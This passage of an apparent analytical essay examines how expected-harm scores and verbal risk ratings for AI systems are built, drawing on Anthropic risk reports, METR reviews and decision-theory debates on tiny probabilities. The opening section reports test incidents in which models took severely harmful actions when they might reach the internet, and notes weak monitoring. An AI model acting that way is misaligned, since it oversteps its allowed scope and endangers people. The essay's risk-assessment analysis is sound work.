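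The incidents also show that a model with a low average rate of harm can still be dangerous in some contexts. The three disclosed in July involved six of about 141,000 test runs in which a model might have been able to reach the internet, or roughly 1 in 23,500. But when Anthropic simulated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, though only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

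This evidence affects several factors in the sum. Anthropic says the incidents changed its view of how serious the consequences of known failures can be, which raises H for known misalignment. With the invented figures, a tenfold increase in that H would raise the total only from 56 to 65.

The effect on P for unknown misalignment could be much larger. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. By the earlier formula for hidden dispositions, cutting the assumed chance of detection from 90 to 50 percent raises the posterior about fivefold. A fivefold increase in the pervasive term would bring the total to 256, close to the 300 that came from lower confidence alone. A reader who saw only the two totals could not tell which change had happened.

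The date of the fourth incident strengthens the case that the incidents were informative. The incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and took place in January 2026, a month before Anthropic rated the risk "very low", but the company did not find it until August. The February rating therefore relied on a record that was missing this incident.

Other details make the worst possibilities seem less likely. The models never pursued anything beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. The internal research model in one incident stopped when it realised that the systems were real, although it carried on in most of the reruns from that transcript. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. One would expect this from models that are too eager to finish a task, and it provides little evidence that they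 have hidden long-term aims.

The incidents were therefore good evidence that Anthropic's tests could miss serious misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence that a catastrophe was likely. They justify raising the rating somewhat, but how much depends on how an assessor uses reckless behaviour in a test to estimate the risk from the eight pathways, and none of the incidents establishes how to do that.

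Even without the incidents, the overall rating would have had to be at least "low" if the words have the same meaning throughout the August report. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and Mowshowitz points out that this sets a minimum for the total, since a sum of harms can't be smaller than any of its parts.

### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers can show how much a rating depends on who assigns it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for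 confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions. The unpublished material did not always reassure the reviewers, and some examples in it led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

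Anthropic and METR reached the same rating for partly different reasons, so their ratings of future models could differ. Suppose two assessors both put the pervasive term in the invented example at 50 millionths, and both assume half the harm would be prevented. One thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of pervasive misalignment, which would do a tenth of a full catastrophe's harm. The other thinks the chance is 1 in 20, but that current models could do only a five-hundredth of a full catastrophe's harm. If both expect the next model to be capable of a tenth of that harm, the first assessor's figure stays at 50 millionths, while the second's rises to 2,500 millionths.

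Anthropic and METR differ less than these two assessors, because Anthropic also relies partly on limited capability, including in its claim about covert capabilities. But a rating based on what models can't yet do has to be revised as they improve, while one based on alignment training might still hold. So although Anthropic and METR agree about the August models, they may not agree about the next ones.

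METR's reviews of the earlier sabotage reports drew on more material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other documents. The pilot's conclusion was also broader, because Anthropic argued that its rating for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would apply to future models within a specified scope.

METR's reviewers again saw an unredacted report and other materials for their *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6. They found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places. This is compatible with the harsher verdict in October, since a company can clearly describe evidence that is too weak to rule out misalignment.

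METR also distinguished between agreeing with a rating and endorsing the argument for it when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of a separate danger, automated AI research. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low". For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had extensive access to non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

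### Ratings without numbers

Anthropic publishes these ratings as words, without probabilities. "Low" might mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, so Anthropic and METR could agree on the word while their estimates differ a thousandfold. A reader also cannot tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Verbal ratings are also hard to multiply and add. Ordinary English doesn't define the product of a "very low" probability and a "somewhat low" fraction, or how many "low" risks can be added before the total is no longer low. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the ratings of the parts lead to the overall rating, or which part contributes most. Without a stated unit of harm, they also can't compare the overall rating with another developer's.

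Numbers would have a different disadvantage from "low", because they would suggest more precision than the evidence can support. If Anthropic had announced that the risk rose from 0.002 to 0.01 percent, many readers would have taken these figures for measurements, although most of the factors behind them rest on judgement. If assessors of a single model differ as widely as forecasters of AI risk in general, even the order of magnitude would be open to dispute.

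An error in a risk rating can be hard to assess when the rating is a word. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, changing its description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Readers could see from the correction which word the company had intended, but not how much "low" had overstated the risk.

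## Whether dependence on prior judgement makes the score defective

Anthropic's rating depends on judgement at nearly every step, and METR's reviewers had to use judgement to assess it. A defender of expected-harm scores can accept this but deny that it is a defect, because nobody can estimate a probability from data alone.

Even the bulk term depends on a prior. Suppose two assessors estimate how often a medical assistant's answers lead to a death. One starts at 1 in 2, with the prior Beta(1, 1), and the other at 1 in a million, with Beta(1, 999,999). After 20 deaths in 10 million answers, both estimates are close to 2 in a million. They still differ by about 9 percent because of the priors, but that is less than the random variation in a count of 20. For extinction there are no such data, so each assessor's estimate stays close to their prior. The defender sees the difference between the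 two cases as one of degree.

Leaving out the tail term still relies on prior judgement, because it gives the same total as setting p to zero, and no test can verify that p is zero. Evidence can also never correct an estimate of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. A warning sign strong enough to multiply the odds of catastrophe by a million would raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 1,000, but would leave an estimate of zero unchanged.

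The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a similar point about people who decline to give any probability. Commenting on the philosopher David Thorstad's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he argues that their refusal in effect gives the possibility no weight. He adds that we can often know that some positive estimate is better than zero without knowing exactly which.

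Someone who leaves out the tail may be assuming something weaker than p = 0. A person who compares assistants X and Y by ordinary harm alone assumes only that X's tail probability doesn't exceed Y's by more than 4.5 in 100 million. A figure labelled "ordinary harm" involves no assumption about extinction until somebody treats it as the total. But if an assessor believes that p is one in a million and publishes X's 40 ordinary deaths as the total, she has omitted 99.5 percent of the harm she expects, because that part was hard to measure.

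### Measuring a system and informing a decision

How far this defence succeeds depends on what the score is for. A measurement should change when the system changes and stay roughly the same when another competent assessor takes it. If two nurses carefully took a patient's temperature with the same thermometer and got readings ten degrees apart, the hospital would replace the thermometer.

Expected-harm scores can fail this test badly. If one assessor puts the tail probability at one in a billion, X scores 48 and Y scores 408. If another puts it at one in a million, X scores 8,040 and Y scores 8,400. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal ratios as equal distances, 88 percent of the variation among these four scores comes from the assessor and only 6 percent from the assistant. The rest arises because the ratio between the assistants' scores is much larger for the first assessor than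 for the second. Without the tail term, all the variation would come from the assistants.

A person making a decision needs her own best judgement, including reasons that other people don't share. If a hospital director has good grounds for thinking a model dangerous, a figure that every assessor could accept may be less useful to her than her own. She shouldn't discard her figure just because another director would reach a different one.

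*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), from the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares two bets that each pay $100. One depends on a fair coin, and the other on whether a little-known business goes public, which the investor guesses is 60 percent likely but cautiously marks down to 50. Both bets are worth $50 in expectation, so the two probabilities are interchangeable for a single choice. However, they differ in what the investor should do next, because an afternoon's research might change the estimate for the business but not for the coin.

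### A buyer and a regulator

A hospital group choosing between two assistants, X and Y, might see published scores of 8,040 for X and 408 for Y. X's assessor put the tail probability at one in a million, while Y's put it at one in a billion. If the group reads the scores as measurements, it will conclude that Y is about twenty times safer and buy it, even though Y does ten times as much ordinary harm as X.

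She does better by using her own probabilities for both assistants. If she has no reason to think one is more likely than the other to cause a catastrophe, the tail terms cancel and she buys X. If she has a reason, such as X's much greater skill at breaking into other computer systems, she must judge whether it adds more than 4.5 in 100 million to the yearly chance of extinction. Her answer will be rough, but any method of choosing involves some answer to that question.

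Her purchase also causes only a small part of the harm in either score. If the group accounts for one ten-thousandth of all use, choosing X prevents 0.036 ordinary deaths a year. If catastrophe would come from use, the group's share of that risk shrinks in the same proportion, and the threshold of 4.5 in 100 million still applies. But some dangers arise inside the developer's company, for instance if a model undermines safety research, and a customer affects those only slightly, through the developer's revenue. If the purchase is responsible for one ten-millionth of that risk, X's tail probability would have to exceed Y's by 4.5 in 100,000, a thousand times the earlier threshold, before Y became the better choice. A decision should therefore depend on how much the choice changes the probability of extinction, which may be far less than the probability in the published score.

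A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release compares releasing it with not releasing it. Suppose the model would prevent 5,000 deaths a year through better diagnosis and cause 400 through ordinary errors, a net gain of 4,600 lives. Release then saves lives in expectation only if it adds less than 4,600 divided by the world population of eight billion, or 575 in a billion, to the yearly chance of extinction. An official who wants to minimise expected deaths and approves the model is acting as if the added risk is below that figure, even if the paperwork doesn't state a probability.

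But a regulator also has to treat applicants alike. An official who puts the added risk at one in ten million would approve the model, while a colleague who puts it at one in a million would block it, and the developer could fairly complain that the result depended on which official assessed it. A regulator therefore needs some of the agreement we expect between people measuring the same thing. It could require every official to use the same probability for similar systems, but somebody would still have to choose that probability, and a shared figure could not reflect differences between the systems.

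Letting developers supply the probability of extinction would be worse. A developer who lowers its estimate from one in a million to one in ten million removes 7,200 expected deaths from the score without changing the model, and no test can show that the new estimate is wrong. A buyer who makes an estimate for her own use has no such incentive to lower it.

The difference between GiveWell's coin and its business matters to the regulator too. An estimate of one in a million might be the average of a 90 percent chance that release adds a one-in-a-billion risk and a 10 percent chance that it adds a one-in-100,000 risk. Based on the average, the regulator should block the model. But if a study could establish which figure was right, the regulator would have a 90 percent chance of approving the model afterwards, and the expected gain would be more than 4,100 lives a year. A regulator given only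 the one-in-a-million figure would not know that the study was worth commissioning.

### Who has to justify a small probability

In that example, a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous outweighs a 90 percent chance that it is nearly harmless. Chappell and Thorstad disagree about how much such reasoning can establish. Their debate is about longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a leading moral priority, and in particular the "time of perils" hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the risk of human extinction is high now but will fall within a few centuries and stay very low. Surviving this century could secure an enormous future if the hypothesis is true, but would achieve much less if the risk stays high, because humanity would probably die out before long anyway.

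Thorstad had called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive. Chappell replied in an essay, "Rule High Stakes In, Not Out", that a hypothesis can matter a great deal without being probable. Someone unsure which of several models of the future is correct should average over them:

Expected stakes = the sum, over all models, of credence in the model × stakes if it is correct

If someone has 99 percent credence in a model where the stakes are 1 and 1 percent in a model where they are a million, the expected stakes are about 10,001. Raising the first credence to 99.9 percent still leaves the expected stakes at about 1,001. In Chappell's view, a critic therefore has to show that every high-stakes model is extremely unlikely, unless some opposite possibility cancels it out. The same averaging raised the invented Anthropic total when the assessor allowed a 10 percent chance that her whole argument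 was wrong.

In his December 2025 post, Thorstad objects to the 1 percent figure but not to the multiplication. He describes a "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone defends a claim by giving it a substantial probability without offering substantial new evidence. He thinks the claims behind longtermism are initially implausible and poorly supported, including the claim that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk that people can readily reduce.

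Thorstad compares the gambit with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite heavenly reward makes it rational to believe in God. Critics have long replied that a different god might punish the same belief. Thorstad calls this the naming game, since anyone can name another possibility with enormous stakes. His own example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would readily give it a probability below 10^−100. He argues that naming further possibilities settles nothing until someone shows that one is more likely than another.

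Most detailed claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because there are countless incompatible ones and at most one can be true. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that support the largest estimates require extinction risk to be startlingly high now, perhaps 10 to 20 percent this century, then to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries and stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Thorstad doubts that this combination should be given a probability anywhere near 1 percent.

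Thorstad adds that each use of the gambit greatly reduces the expected value. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom he quotes, starts with a possible future of 10^52 happy people and gives that figure a 0.01 percent chance of being right, which still leaves 10^48 expected people. A number that large stays large after many such reductions, but the eight billion in an expected-harm score doesn't. If extinction requires five steps and each has a 1 percent chance given the ones before it, p is 1 in 10 billion and the tail term is 0.8 deaths.

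Chappell replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions extreme, such as the apparent one that interstellar colonisation could not happen within two thousand years. He thinks that demanding extensive argument from only one side biases the debate, and that anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer reasons that person can accept. He also said that his essay was about how to reason with several models, and that the 1 percent figure in it was only an illustration.

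Chappell is right about averaging, because an assessor who uses only the most likely account of a system will underestimate the expected harm whenever a less likely account is much worse. But averaging doesn't determine the credences, so it can't settle by itself whether the expected stakes are high. It is easier to decide who must justify the credences behind a published score than those in a dispute between two philosophers. The assessor is asking other people to rely on the score and so owes them reasons for p, whether it is 1 percent or one in a trillion.

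The naming game also shows that many harm scores leave out the risk of blocking a release. A regulator might think there is a one-in-a-million chance that releasing a model leads to extinction, but a 0.9-in-a-million chance that blocking it does, perhaps because a less careful developer takes its place. Release then adds only one in ten million to the risk, or 800 expected deaths a year, and the regulator should allow the model from the earlier example. A score that counts only the risk from release would lead the regulator to block it.

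### Pascal's mugging and the price of ignoring small probabilities

If a tiny probability of a vast outcome can decide a choice, anyone can exploit the person choosing by inventing a vast outcome. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger claims to have magic powers and offers Pascal a huge reward in return for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. He values the money in the wallet at one happy day, so once the mugger promises more than 10 quadrillion happy days, handing it over has the higher expected value, and Pascal agrees. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem, had earlier described a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless he gets five dollars.

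The mugger succeeds because he can always promise or threaten more. If the assessor counts only people alive today, he can threaten at most about eight billion deaths, and a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of that adds less than a millionth of a death to the score. If the assessor counts future generations without limit, the mugger can name as many victims as he needs. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger appeals to research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential instead of magic.

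Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes from such cases that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, they will almost certainly end up poor and close to death, needlessly. The idea dates back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, but its supporters have never agreed on where to set the cut-off. Thorstad lists proposals of about 1 in 100,000 (the Marquis de Condorcet), 1 in a million (Émile Borel) and 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton).

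| Cut-off | p = 0.9 in a million | p = 1.1 in a million | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,240 | 8,840 | 8,000,040 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | 7,240 | 8,840 | 8,000,040 |
| 1 in a million | 40 | 8,840 | 8,000,040 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 40 | 8,000,040 |

Monton's cut-off is too low to remove any of these estimates. With Borel's cut-off, two assessors who nearly agree about extinction publish scores that differ by a factor of 221. The score no longer depends on p below the cut-off, but it depends heavily on the choice of cut-off, and no test of X can show which cut-off is right.

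The result also depends on how the assessor divides up the possibilities, as Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory*. If X could cause extinction through a pandemic, a war, a cyberattack or a loss of human control, each with a probability of 0.3 in a million, every route falls below Borel's cut-off although the total is above it. A regulator who applied the same cut-off to each of a thousand models with a tail probability of 0.9 in a million would count none of them as dangerous, although together they would account for 7.2 million expected deaths a year.

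Defenders of acting on small probabilities point out that people sensibly wear helmets against a one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts the example but denies that it justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, uses a non-probabilistic conception of risk to try to say which risks people may ignore. The cut-off might then not depend on the disputed value of p, but assessors would still have to agree on which risks qualify as ignorable.

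Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty goes beyond the choice of cut-off. They describe a dying person who holds a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of exchanges, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability of receiving it by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

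A theory can respond in three ways. A reckless theory accepts every exchange, so it would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. A timid theory rejects at least one exchange, however large the prize. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find all three very hard to accept.

The paradox also has a version for harms, which fits a score better. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, states the reckless view as the claim that, for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. An expected-harm score with no limit on severity implies this view, while capping severity or ignoring probabilities below a cut-off makes the score timid.

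Timidity leads to strange rankings near a cut-off. The simple rule fails when every possible outcome is improbable, so Beckstead and Thomas revise it to ignore only the most extreme outcomes, up to a set total probability, except to break ties. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, the revised rule still ranks a system with a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of killing a thousand people as worse than one with a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of killing everybody. A developer could improve a system's score by making a disaster slightly less likely and millions of times larger. Beckstead and Thomas call the harm version of this rule untenable.

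A cap on severity makes rankings depend on past events if it applies to total harm in the world. If the cap is a million deaths, a system that kills a thousand people adds nothing to the harm counted in a year when a war has already killed a million. An assessor can avoid this by capping only the harm the system causes.

Recklessness has its own problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player wins 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. The gamble is therefore better, by this measure, than any prize she could win, and she would always want to swap her winnings for another turn. Given weak assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation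 that could build a utopia but instead spends nearly everything on research into infinite value, although success is almost certainly impossible.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, still thinks the reckless answer is better. His main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one life, and spending it on speculative physics, which has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value favours the physics even if the chance is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that this seems absurd to him too, but argues that avoiding it has worse implications. People who reject it must turn down attractive trade-offs like the devil's. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or choose differently because of absurdly small differences in probability. Their rankings will depend on remote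 events, such as what happened in ancient Egypt, and they will often not rank two gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more.

Much of this dispute matters less for a score that counts only people alive today. Going from one death to eight billion takes fewer than ten of the devil's tenfold steps, and the probability falls by only about 1 percent over those steps. Limiting the score to a stated population therefore helps, because readers can see who counts and the mugger can't raise the stakes by adding more people. But p is still just as disputed, and the choice of population is still a moral one.

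Uncertainty about that moral choice can bring the problem back. Suppose an assessor has 99 percent credence that only present people count and 1 percent that she should count a million years of descendants, which earlier gave an S of 130 trillion. If she averages the two severities, weighted by her credences, S is about 1.3 trillion, more than 160 times the present population. Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result. If someone handles uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility, and prefers any option that is better according to every theory she takes seriously, then any credence in a reckless theory makes her own preferences reckless.

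### Reasons for an estimate that nobody can test

An assessor who can't test p can still have better or worse reasons for it. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* describes the philosopher Adam Elga's example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. This evidence doesn't suggest any particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Many philosophers would give a range, such as 10 to 80 percent. If an assessor's evidence about extinction is equally uninformative, readers can't tell that from a single figure for p.

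Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that the quality of our knowledge can sometimes justify treating low probabilities as zero. That may be a sensible response to Pascal's mugging, but in an expected-harm score it would replace a poorly supported estimate with a zero that may have even less support.

Intuitive estimates of very small probabilities may also be unreliable. Wilkinson cites research in which jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. An assessor who says "one in a million" because it sounds small enough might as easily have said one in a hundred million, which would cut X's score from 8,040 to 120.

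A second assessor reaches the same figure but, unlike the first, gives steps that others can check. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model would attempt something catastrophic this year, a 1 in 100 chance that the attempt would get past the safeguards, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the resulting disaster would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives 1 in a million. If a test then shows that similar attempts get past the safeguards 1 time in 10, he has to raise his estimate to 1 in 100,000 or explain why the test doesn't apply.

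Dividing the estimate into steps can also mislead. Each extra step lowers the product, so an assessor who wants a small answer can keep adding steps, and one who lists a single route to catastrophe leaves out all the others. Critics should therefore ask whether each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and how much probability the assessor has allowed for unlisted routes. They can also test the reasoning on other cases. If it would have produced a high chance of extinction for every powerful technology of the past century, or a negligible one for any system that had not yet failed, we can learn little from it about this model.

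An assessor can also say in advance what would change the estimate, and by how much. She might commit to multiplying p by five if a model hides its abilities during a test, and to halving it if an independent team finds no such behaviour after a thorough search. If either happens, outsiders can see whether she does so. This lets them catch an assessor who never lets bad news affect p, although they still can't check p itself.

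These standards apply equally to low estimates. A developer who puts p at one in a billion has to explain why each route to catastrophe is so unlikely, because a record without catastrophes supports only the far weaker bound from the rule of three. A buyer or regulator with two explained estimates can find the step that accounts for most of the difference and decide which assessor to believe on that step. But if the assessors disagree about whether a disaster would kill everyone, both may have good reasons and their estimates may still differ by a factor of a thousand.

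## Reporting ordinary harm and catastrophic risk as two separate figures

The hospital group in the previous section could buy the more harmful assistant because each published score combined a count of deaths with an assessor's opinion about extinction. Assessors can prevent this by reporting the two separately. Each assessor publishes the bulk term with its sampling error and, beside it, the tail probability, its source, the severity weight and the assessor's name. If the assessors of X and Y had counted every death from ordinary errors over one year, their reports might look like this.

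| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths per year | 40 (95% interval 29 to 54) | 400 (95% interval 362 to 441) |
| Yearly probability of extinction | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Source of that probability | Judgement of assessor A | Judgement of assessor B |
| Severity of extinction | 8 billion deaths | 8 billion deaths |

The intervals allow for chance variation in a year's count and are far apart, so the difference in ordinary harm is almost certainly real. The buyer can also see that the two probabilities came from different assessors, so she can ask A to rate Y and B to rate X. If each assessor gives X and Y the same probability of extinction, X is the better choice on either assessor's figures, and she doesn't have to decide which assessor is right.

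Nobody could recover this information from the sum. An assistant that causes 8,032 ordinary deaths a year and has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction would have the same score as X, 8,040, even though its developer should worry mainly about everyday errors and X's developer mainly about catastrophe.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Risk analysts objected to single products long before anyone scored AI systems. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario s has a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

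R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

They reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because a rare disaster and a frequent mishap can have the same product. For example, if extinction means eight billion deaths, a 1 in 200 million chance of extinction has the same expected death toll as 40 certain deaths.

An analyst can sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The result is a risk curve, which shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. The expected value is only the mean of this distribution, and Kaplan and Garrick consider a single number "not a big enough concept" to communicate risk. The two figures for X roughly describe its curve, with a few dozen deaths almost certain and a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies.

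Kaplan and Garrick also give a reason for naming the assessor. They describe a man who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have called it safe to reach inside, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Risk in their sense depends on what the observer knows, although they think two rational people with the same information must agree. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued for months without agreeing, but they never shared all their background knowledge, and perhaps nobody could. A published source at least lets readers see what an assessor relied on.

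Critics of a well-known study of nuclear reactor safety had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" and assigning it a probability, using the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. That fact is weak evidence about something as rare as extinction, as the rule of three shows. But an explicit entry for unlisted routes to catastrophe lets readers see how much probability the assessor has assigned to them, and object if it is zero.

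### Averages for ordinary years and terrible ones

In 1984, E. L. Asbeck and Yacov Haimes introduced the partitioned multiobjective risk method, a more formal way to separate the two kinds of harm. According to *Multiobjective risk-impact analysis method*, it was meant to overcome the difficulty of measuring catastrophes and frequent minor harms on a common scale. The analyst divides the possible outcomes into ranges and calculates a conditional expectation for each, meaning the average damage if the outcome falls in that range. *Generalized Quantification of Risk Associated with Extreme Events* (Mitsiopoulos and Haimes, 1989) describes the usual three ranges as frequent outcomes with small consequences, intermediate ones, and rare outcomes with severe consequences. The decision-maker then treats the averages as separate objectives.

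Two ranges are enough for an example. Assistant Z, also invented, has four possible yearly death tolls.

| Deaths in the year | Probability | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98.9% | 39.56 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.0999% | 99.9 |
| 8 billion | 0.0001% | 8,000 |

The expected toll is about 8,149 deaths, a number that resembles none of the four outcomes. Now separate the worst 1 in 1,000 years from the rest. The bottom two rows have a combined probability of 0.001, so the averages are

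Worst years: (99.9 + 8,000) / 0.001 ≈ 8.1 million deaths

All other years: (39.56 + 10) / 0.999 ≈ 50 deaths

Haimes (1992), in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value*, argues that managers care about the particular case they face rather than the average result of many similar risks. Separate averages for ordinary harm and catastrophic risk come closer than a single combined average to describing what could happen in a given year.

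The average harm within each range is not enough by itself. If the worst range contains only extinction, its average is eight billion deaths for every AI system, however safe or dangerous. Only the probability of that range then distinguishes one system from another, so the assessor has to publish it as well.

### Where to draw the line

Suppose the analyst separates only the worst one year in a million. The average for Z's worst years rises from 8.1 million deaths to eight billion, and the average for all other years rises from 50 to 149, although nothing about Z has changed. *Probability distributions and their partitioning* (Karlsson and Haimes, 1988) studies this sensitivity and points out that the averages also depend on the probability distribution the analyst assumes.

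Moving the line between ordinary and catastrophic harm can change which option looks safer. *Risk Analysis for Dam Safety Evaluation* (Stedinger, Heath and Thompson, 1996) compares a hypothetical dam with a modified version that is higher and has a wider spillway. The existing dam has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, and a failure would cost $70 million. The modified dam's yearly chance of failure is about 1 in 100,000, but a failure would cause $100 million in damage because the dam holds back more water.

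| Range of outcomes | Existing dam | Modified dam |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage in the worst 1 in 10,000 years | $70 million | $23 million |
| Average damage in the worst 1 in 100,000 years | $70 million | $100 million |

The modified dam looks three times better with the first line and clearly worse with the second. Stedinger and colleagues think this is reason enough to question the method.

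The same example also gives a strong reason not to rely on the sum, which obscures whichever part is smaller. Expected damage is $480,800 a year for the existing dam and $484,100 for the modified one, a difference of less than 1 percent, so the total doesn't show that one dam is ten times as likely to fail. Failures contribute only about $7,000 a year to the existing dam's total, and ordinary floods account for nearly all the rest. For X the proportions are reversed, and the total shows almost nothing about ordinary harm.

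Stedinger and colleagues avoid choosing a single threshold by plotting the expected damage from all events above each level of damage. For Z, events that kill more than 10,000 people contribute about 8,100 expected deaths, and those that kill more than a million contribute 8,000. This works well for dams, where engineers can estimate the probability of a flood from rainfall records. For extinction, the plot would again multiply the disputed probability by eight billion. An assessor who wants to keep the dispute visible should plot the probability of exceeding each level instead.

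An assessor who wants only two figures could sensibly put harm that someone has counted or sampled in the first and every unobserved disaster in the second. Anthropic also separates known from unknown misalignment according to the evidence. The second figure must then cover more than extinction. Z's disasters with 100,000 deaths contribute about 100 expected deaths a year, twice as many as its more ordinary outcomes, and a report that covered only counted deaths and extinction would omit them.

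Assessors should state where they draw the line between ordinary and catastrophic harm so that others can use the same one. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the expert survey from the second section, defines a catastrophic outcome and reports its probability separately from expected severity. The experts put this probability at 10 percent or more over five years for 18 of the 24 risks. Readers who know the definition will not mistake these figures for probabilities of extinction, because a year of very large fraud losses could also count as catastrophic.

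### When neither model is better on both figures

A single score ranks all models, but two figures leave some pairs unranked. One model is better than another if it is no worse on either figure and better on at least one. If each model is better on one figure, someone has to decide how many ordinary deaths to treat as equivalent to a given increase in the chance of extinction before the two can be ranked.

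Suppose assessor A rates both assistants and gives X a tail probability of 2 in a million and Y 1 in a million, because X is better at breaking into computer systems. Choosing X then prevents 360 ordinary deaths a year but adds one in a million to the chance of extinction. The two assistants are equally good if extinction is as bad as

360 / 0.000001 = 360 million deaths

Anyone who accepts these probabilities and thinks extinction is worse than that should choose Y. This includes people who count only the present population and people who also count a million years of descendants, so they can agree on Y without settling whether descendants count. If the probabilities differed by only 1 in 100 million, the threshold would be 36 billion deaths, and the first group would choose X and the second would choose Y.

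Safety tests often give no clear ranking between two models, because each does better on a different measure. *DeepSight* (2026) evaluated 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk from advanced AI. No model came first on more than two of the nine, and GLM-4.5-Air, which came last overall, scored best on one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) tested twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them consistently. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick 42 percent of the time, 21 times the rate for the next-worst model, but on another it had one of the lowest rates of misaligned behaviour.

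Weights can turn such results into a ranking, but the ranking then depends on who chooses the weights. *aiXamine* (2026) combined nine scores for each model using six sets of weights, meant for users with different priorities, and four different models came first. None of these tests estimates the chance of extinction, but they show that splitting a score into more figures leaves readers with fewer clear comparisons. If the figures were unrelated, one model would be better on both of two figures in half of all pairs of models, but better on all of nine figures in only 1 pair in 256.

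### Publishing the break-even probability

Readers can supply their own tail probability more easily if the assessor also publishes the break-even probability, which is 5 in a billion for X and 50 in a billion for Y. If b stands for this figure, the full score is

Score = B × (1 + p/b)

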